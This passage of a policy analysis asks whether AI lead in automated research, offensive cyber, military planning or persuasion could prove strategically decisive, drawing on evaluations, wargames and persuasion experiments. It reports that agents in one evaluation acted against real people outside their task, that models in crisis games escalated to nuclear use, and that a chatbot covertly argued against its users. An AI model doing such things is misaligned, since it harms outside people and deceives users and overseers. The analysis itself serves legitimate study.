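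The usual reply is that *f* will not stay fixed, because faster research produces better systems, which take over more of the remaining work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads fast enough from task to task. In one simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced explosive growth within six years. This shows that Amdahl's law alone does not rule out explosive growth, but it provides little evidence about how fast automation will actually spread. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

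Computing power is a harder constraint to overcome. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. Their labor could substitute for chips if they can make progress by designing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. But if progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the training runs of the best current models, the extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

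Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as wages and chip prices changed between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labor can readily replace chips and 0 if it cannot replace them at all. The result was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0, when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The same 27 observations therefore support an intelligence explosion under one assumption and nearly rule it out under the other. The inputs were also rough, because Whitfill and Wu lacked better data and assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in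 every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests a way around the compute constraint. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could support more and more experiments. But if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the best models, the same algorithms will also make those models larger in effect, and the number of experiments a company can run will stay the same. The dispute depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Researchers can already make some such predictions, and automated researchers might get better at it.

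A compute bottleneck also might take effect too late to matter for strategy. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses one standard formula in which labor and chips are complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers with no additional chips would still make software progress about 30 times faster, which would be enough to worry a rival state.

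### Where the experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought together researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it now. They disagreed widely about how likely it is. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a plateau while AI still falls short of people in at least some important areas.

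Participants disagreed because they pictured research differently. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the work and multiply productivity by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Others expected just as much automation but thought each discovery would yield too little to keep the feedback loop going. Some expected people to keep control of a fixed set of tasks, such as setting research directions, which would limit progress as Amdahl's law predicts. Others held an "expanding pie" view, in which people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so research could become very fast with people still at the center.

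Chan and colleagues lean toward the first group. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with an explosion, and that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one but are probably getting close.

Salvaggio is much less convinced. He was responding to METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Developers have made large gains in programming and mathematics by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real, but denies that they show progress in the other skills that self-improvement requires. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering, but they did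 not use feedback well or recognize when an approach had failed and they should start again.

This is better evidence about open-ended research than a programming test. But it describes the models of mid-2026, and much of AI research consists of checkable tasks, such as making a training run cheaper. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples, and discusses the common observation that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent could make research much faster for a while and then run out of easy improvements.

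Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. At the time of the workshop, models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People expecting slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while people expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI takes over a new task, the first group can say the task was unusually easy to define and check, while the second can see it as a step toward automating the rest.

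Stronger evidence could come from experiments, surveys and company disclosures. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If teams with many automated researchers and few chips kept finding improvements that worked at full scale, the computing-power objection would be much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Companies could also disclose how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labor. A few companies hold almost all of this information, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend on what those companies choose to release.

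### From AI research to military power

Even if the loop works and one state has by far the best AI researchers, it won't necessarily have the best weapons. Some participants in the CSET workshop found it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to how much data the systems need to learn a new task, and how often progress depends on real experiments that each have to finish before anyone can design the next. Simulations and automated laboratories might reduce the delay in some fields.

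Cunningham and colleagues model this distinction by separating "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while progressing much more slowly in fields such as engineering. They consider an acceleration limited to easily checked fields, such as software and mathematics, more likely in the near term than a general one. In that case, a state that won the race in AI research might excel at programming while its missiles remained ordinary.

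The length of the lead matters too. In the 17-month scenario of Chan and colleagues, a rival three months behind would end up behind by roughly a year and a half of progress at today's pace. The leader would have three months to use that advantage before the rival reached the same level. That is enough time to copy new software to thousands of computers, so the advantage could matter in cyber operations or in an attempt to sabotage the rival's AI project. It is too short to put sensors across an ocean or build a missile defense. For those, the leader would have to stay ahead for years, or use its first few months to stop the rival from catching up. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains and regulation could hold back technology even if AI became superhuman at almost everything, and their example of a modest lead that becomes decisive is in cyberspace.

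The leader would also have to keep its progress secret, since rivals that learned of it could speed up their own projects or attack. Toner and colleagues think that progress could accelerate enormously inside AI companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the outside world. In the 17-month scenario, a rival that found out after six months would still have eleven months to respond, while one that found out at the end would already face a far more capable opponent.

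Rivals might also copy the results. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones. That figure is a poor guide to how quickly rivals could copy a secret project, because developers of open models can study and imitate a product on the market, but not a system that a company uses only internally. Stealing the model's weights would be quicker and would immediately give a rival the same software quality, but the rival would still need chips to run the copies. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many automated researchers, and in the simple model its research would advance at a tenth of the leader's speed from the same starting point.

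## Would superior offensive cyber capability be decisive?

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems to spy on them, alter them or shut them down. A cyberattack is software and requires no new factories or ships, so even a lead of a few months might be long enough to exploit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a June 2026 press report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

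### What could a cyber lead threaten?

Power grids, banks and hospitals are the easiest targets. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, predicts that automated attacks will be highly opportunistic and exploit years of underinvestment in security. A state might threaten a blackout to win a concession, but a blackout doesn't disarm the victim, which can retaliate with cyberattacks or missiles.

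A cyberattack on military networks could matter more if it came just before a conventional attack. A force that cannot pass orders or trust its radar fights badly until it restores its systems, but the attacker needs ships and troops ready to strike before then.

A state that could read its rival's secret communications would gain an advantage without damaging anything, because it would learn the rival's plans and bargaining positions. The rival might never find out, and so might never change its codes.

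Nuclear command is the hardest target. The Council on Foreign Relations essay warns that a self-improving cyber weapon could penetrate heavily defended military networks and breach command and control, but it gives no argument for this. To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose an attacker has to silence 20 separate command links at once and has a 90% chance of success with each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 12% chance of silencing all 20. At 99% per link, that rises to 82%, which still leaves almost one chance in five that the enemy can order a nuclear strike. The chances might not be independent, however, since if every link ran the same software, one flaw could let the attacker silence them all.

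The rival's AI laboratories may be a more tempting target than its missiles, because sabotaging them could make a temporary lead permanent.

### Why might the advantage disappear?

Many intrusions depend on software flaws that let outsiders do things the designers did not intend. A flaw unknown to the software's makers is called a "zero-day". Once the makers learn of it, they can issue a patch, and the flaw becomes useless on systems whose owners install it. An attacker therefore risks losing a flaw each time it uses one, and routine updates may remove others, so it can't be sure how many will still work in a crisis. The most sensitive systems may also have no connection to outside networks. To reach those, the attacker needs human help or physical access, which a better model does not supply.

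Defenders can also use AI. RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still make a difference, such as niche skills, operations against physical machinery, and insiders. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws before they release it, when attackers cannot yet search it.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until owners install the patch. On average, the number of known but unrepaired flaws equals the rate at which people find them multiplied by the time they take to fix. If researchers find 100 flaws a month and repairs take two months, 200 are open at any time. If AI raises discoveries to 1,000 a month, repair time must fall to six days to keep the number at 200. Defenders could benefit in the long run as old flaws run out, but until then attackers may have more unrepaired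 flaws to exploit.

Patches can even help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

### What do cyber evaluations measure?

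The narrowest tests are isolated challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its challenges. It uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

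Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the faster trend. By then the challenges could hardly measure them, because only six tasks were eight hours or longer and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

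A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack, from entry to a set objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the institute's hardest range, which has strong security controls and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

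| Range | Security | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Because the samples are small, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the contrast on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

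Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists ways the test was easier than a real attack. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a standard Windows defense because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. However, the models might have done better with more computing power, better scaffolding or a human guide. Developers' safeguards against misuse were off, which is the right setting for a treaty because a government could remove them from its own model.

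The third kind of test uses real software. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to give GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and a mobile device. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category, and GPT-6 Astra did not break into any fully hardened target.

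Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). So the labels did not match what was hard for the models. An inspection threshold defined as "solves Hard challenges" would have the same problem.

### How big a step was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, which critics suspected was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploitation (turning a known flaw into a working attack). On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

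The two models had looked nearly equal at first because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and because scores on several older benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguished the best models. Newer, harder tests, including one built on 898 real flaws, showed the difference.

Epoch AI could not measure discovery, the ability to find unknown flaws, nearly as well, because no unsaturated benchmark tested it. Instead, it counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above that level in May. The rise is hard to interpret because companies were also spending far more on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the heavily audited software curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer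 saw no evidence that the model outperformed earlier tools. Still, Epoch AI thinks the model's lower rate of false alarms may have practical value, since people have to check every report.

### Could AI break secret codes?

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to halve HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

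The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES remains safe because the attack covers only seven of its ten rounds of scrambling and needs more encrypted messages than anyone could collect. Neither result gives anyone access to a rival's communications. But Anthropic reports that a year earlier its models could not break the most basic ciphers.

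Inspecting for this ability could produce the secret that the treaty was meant to keep one side from holding, if a model broke a cipher in current use during a test. Tests on real software raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Irregular is reporting the flaws it found to the parties responsible, but two rival governments would first have to agree on who may see any flaws found in their tests.

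### What do the tests leave out?

The most important thing missing from simulated tests is a live opponent. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, reports that AI agents often set off decoys and left warning signs in simulated networks with some defensive pressure. Later models are better at breaking in, but perhaps no better at hiding. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Failure also has few consequences in a simulation. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but a real defender who notices the first attempt may block the other nine.

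A military attacker also needs to know its target. An army's command system may run software that no outsider has seen, and a tester cannot easily build a copy of it. The runs on Zero Energy lasted hours or days, so they did not test whether an attacker could keep its access for years, as a spy service may have to, while the owners replace machines and change passwords. And no cyber range can show whether a government that loses its power grid for a week will give in, retaliate or become more determined.

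Testers can make evaluations more realistic, but doing so carries some risk. In a 2026 AISI evaluation, AI agents with internet access took action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work.

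Scaffolding, the supporting software around a model, can also change how models rank. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap scaffolding then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Inspectors who tested the models without it would have wrongly passed some of them.

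### How long would a lead last?

The best public evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the closed frontier in cyber capability by six to seven months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates cover different models and tests, so they do not show that the gap has started to widen again.

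If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model six and a half months ahead can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long. Even a small difference on a scale can mean the difference between complete success and complete failure against a particular network, as it did on Zero Energy. A follower can make up some of the gap with more attempts. AISI calculated that one long run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model was considerably weaker.

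The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between states. China's government may have access to better models than Chinese companies publish, and American laboratories also have unreleased ones. The effects of a lead can also outlast it, because an attacker that gets into a rival's networks during its six months of superiority may still be there after the rival has caught up.

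### Can restricted release protect the defenders?

Developers can use the same months to strengthen defenses. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits so they could fix their software before others had an equally good model. OpenAI followed a similar policy in August, giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

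The main difficulty has been fixing the flaws. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings reported by Anthropic. Only 2,736 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger, and 202 were listed as fixed. The security expert Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic points out that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so public figures lag. That explains some of the delay in publication, but only about a tenth of the findings had even reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support toward fixing flaws and deploying the patches.

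Glasswing therefore seems a useful but partial counter, and it does little to reassure a rival. If American companies repair their networks with a model that Chinese defenders cannot use, the United States becomes safer from retaliation but keeps its ability to attack. Washington has already treated access as a matter of national advantage. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. China has its own alternatives, however. RUSI mentions that 360 Digital Security Group, a Chinese company, internally developed a system for finding flaws.

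### Is cyber a better basis for a threshold than automated research?

Of the five tests of decisiveness, cyber capability meets speed most clearly, since a model can compromise a well-protected simulated network in less than a day. The advantage could be large against civilian infrastructure but is unproven against hardened military systems. Its duration is doubtful, because rivals copy the models within months and patches remove individual flaws. A nuclear state can still retaliate as long as some of its command links survive. A cyber advantage is easier to convert into power than an advantage in submarine detection, but the attacker still has to follow up with military force or a demand that the victim will accept. A cyber lead alone is therefore unlikely to be decisive against a nuclear power, though it could become decisive if the leader used it to cripple the rival's AI program and keep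 its own lead growing.

Cyber ability is easier to test than automated research. A model either gains control of a test network or it does not, and the test can take hours and cost a few hundred dollars. Judging whether AI systems can replace human researchers may take months and require expert opinions about the quality of the systems' ideas. But cyber tests use imitation targets, and the results may not carry over to a defended military network. Inspectors could at least observe automated research in the laboratory where it takes place.

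A cyber threshold would also need constant maintenance. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it succeeded in every completed run. An inspectorate would always need several harder ranges in preparation and would have to keep their designs secret from the governments whose models it was testing.

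## Do military planning and persuasion belong on the list?

Unlike automated research and hacking, which happen mostly inside computers, military planning and persuasion work through people, because officers have to carry out a plan and somebody has to accept an argument. States have always competed at both, so a model far better than any human at either might shift the balance of power between them. The public evidence is much better for persuasion, which researchers have tested on thousands of people, than for military planning, where most of it comes from games.

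### Planning depth

Pruet and colleagues describe how a lead in military planning could appear suddenly. They use the idea of planning depth, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably judge, given realistic limits on time, computing power and information. Many operations contain a "trap", a move that looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. Their classic example is a change in supply arrangements.

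To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a defending army receives 600 tons of supplies a day by railway and could receive 900 through a port. The next four decisions might go like this:

1. The defender moves its supply operation to the port.
2. The attacker destroys a bridge on the railway, which the defender no longer uses.
3. The defender, now better supplied, sends more troops forward.
4. The attacker mines the port. Deliveries stop, and the bridge will take weeks to repair.

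A planner who looks one, two or three decisions ahead compares 900 tons with 600 and chooses the port, while one who looks four ahead compares zero tons with 600 and keeps the railway. Improving from one decision ahead to three makes no difference here, but improving from three to four reverses the choice. An attacker who looks four decisions ahead can set traps that a defender who looks only three ahead will not see.

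Planning further ahead takes much more computing power if the planner examines every possibility. With ten options at each decision, there are 1,000 sequences of three decisions and 10,000 sequences of four, so a side with ten times the computing power can plan only one step further ahead. That step usually changes little, but when it takes the planner past the depth of a common trap, it allows operations that were impossible before, which is why Pruet and colleagues call the link between computing resources and their effects discontinuous.

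War is less predictable than the example. If the attacker has an 80% chance of foreseeing each of the four steps correctly, the sequence works only 41% of the time. But an unreliable trap can still be worth setting. If the attacker gains 100 when the trap works and loses 10 when the opponent declines it, the attacker gains on average whenever the chance of success is above about 9%. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to reduce the resources needed to set such traps, and think states may set more of them even without wanting to escalate.

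The defender can partly protect itself without equal foresight. Guarding the bridge, keeping both routes running or storing a month's supplies would each help against traps that nobody had specifically predicted, though no army can afford every precaution.

All of this describes a mechanism, but Pruet and colleagues report no measurements of any model's planning depth in a military operation. They list the question of what would let AI surpass people at strategy among the uncertainties that AI companies should help resolve.

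### Crisis games

Researchers outside government have mostly studied games in which language models lead imaginary countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis game.

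Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, built a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a contest over resources, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

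On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice in advance. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

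| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or displays. Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

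These results show how the models behaved, and they should worry any government considering a model as a crisis adviser. They are much weaker evidence of skill. The models played only against each other, so a high win rate shows that a model beat two other models, not that it would beat a human staff. Payne's rules also determined what counted as winning. A model that avoided nuclear war by giving up some territory would have lost points, though many real governments would consider that a success.

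The ranking was also unstable. Claude won every game without a deadline and lost most of those with one, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The samples are also small. If deadlines made no difference, Claude's eight wins would still split at least this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6% of the time.

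The predictions come closest to measuring a military skill. On a numerical version of the ladder that reaches 1,000, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But good average accuracy did not prevent decisive errors. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted another threat and lost to a nuclear attack.

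A game can measure skill properly when its rules are complete and everyone agrees on them. Payne mentions that AI has reached superhuman performance in a version of the board game Diplomacy without communication between players, but nobody can write out the rules of a real war in the same way.

### Why is skill at war so hard to test?

To find out whether a model plans a war better than a general staff does, examiners would need to know the readiness of each side's forces, how well their weapons work, how much ammunition they have and what their existing plans are. Governments guard this information closely, especially from a rival's inspectors. OpenAI met a similar obstacle with nuclear weapons. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tracks, states that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

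Inspectors could invent two countries and give every model the same fictional armies to command. They could also plant traps that a model can avoid only by planning a known number of moves ahead. This would be a fair test of general planning ability, but it would not show what a model can do after its owner trains it on classified exercises. A government could submit the ordinary version for inspection and train it on the secret data afterwards.

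Military plans are also hard to check against real outcomes. AISI can rerun a cyberattack on a test network a dozen times and see whether it succeeds, but great-power wars are rare, so testers would have to rely on simulations. The results depend on assumptions about how accurate missiles are and how long soldiers keep fighting. Two governments that disagree about those assumptions will also disagree about which model planned better.

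### How persuasive are the models?

Researchers can test persuasion directly by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

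The human persuaders were experienced and had incentives to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had already held a median of about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
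|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching produced the best human result, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

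The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

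The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects, but they faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

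### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people haven't agreed to an argument. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

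Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. People who open a chatbot to plan a meal or fix a spreadsheet give it few chances to argue about economic policy.

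This is the most useful result for judging persuasion as a strategic weapon, because a foreign government would normally have to work covertly. But it covers only one kind of policy and one way of hiding the persuasion. A chatbot that steered conversations toward politics, or that formed a close relationship with its user over several years, might be more persuasive, but it might also annoy people or make them notice the persuasion.

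In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible outside studies, and he finds no evidence that they are. This is not conclusive, because covert influence is hard to see. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that the laboratory results carry over, and considers AI's persuasive ability much less well understood than its ability in cybersecurity or mathematics.

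### From one opinion to a rival's government

A state that wanted to change policy in a rival democracy by persuasion would first have to reach the voters. One 14-minute conversation with each of ten million people would take about 2.3 million hours of their attention. Computers could easily hold that many conversations, but most people have no reason to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms can use identity checks to keep automated accounts away from their users.

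A popular chatbot already has an audience. If a foreign state secretly turned one against a policy, 30% of the country's voters used it, and it shifted their support by the 1 point that Velez and colleagues found, national support for the policy would fall by 0.3 points. That could decide an extremely close referendum, but no government could plan its strategy around an effect that small.

Views about politicians may also be harder to change than views about policies. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which about 2,300 people discussed the candidates with a chatbot for roughly six minutes. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size leaves most committed supporters still backing their candidate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion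 Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. This is a fairly low bar, because a single advertisement usually has a modest effect.

The target country's political parties can respond by using equally good models to argue the other side, and its government can block a foreign chatbot or expose the campaign. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. A hostile state would not disclose its own intent, so the defenders would have to discover the campaign first. Merely labeling messages as AI-generated does not seem to be enough, according to the evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

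Even a successful campaign would only change what voters think about one question. Before policy changes, the new majority has to elect different people, those people have to act, and courts, civil servants and the armed forces have to go along. In an authoritarian state, public opinion constrains leaders less. Leaders have advisers, secret intelligence and strong interests of their own, and nobody has tested whether a model could talk a leader into a concession that damages the country. Linch gives Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai as examples of the highest human level in diplomacy. The experiments with canvassers and debaters provide almost no information about that kind of ability.

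Hackenburg and colleagues describe another route to influence that depends less on winning arguments. The companies that build the most persuasive models can choose which positions those models defend. If citizens of many countries came to rely on chatbots from one state, its government might gain lasting influence over what they hear. That influence would come from market share, which a test of the model's persuasive ability would not reveal.

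### Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In the April 2025 version, it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also added a second list for risks that need more research before it can measure them or that could weaken its safeguards, but persuasion is not on that list either.

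The new framework tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to causing harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair.

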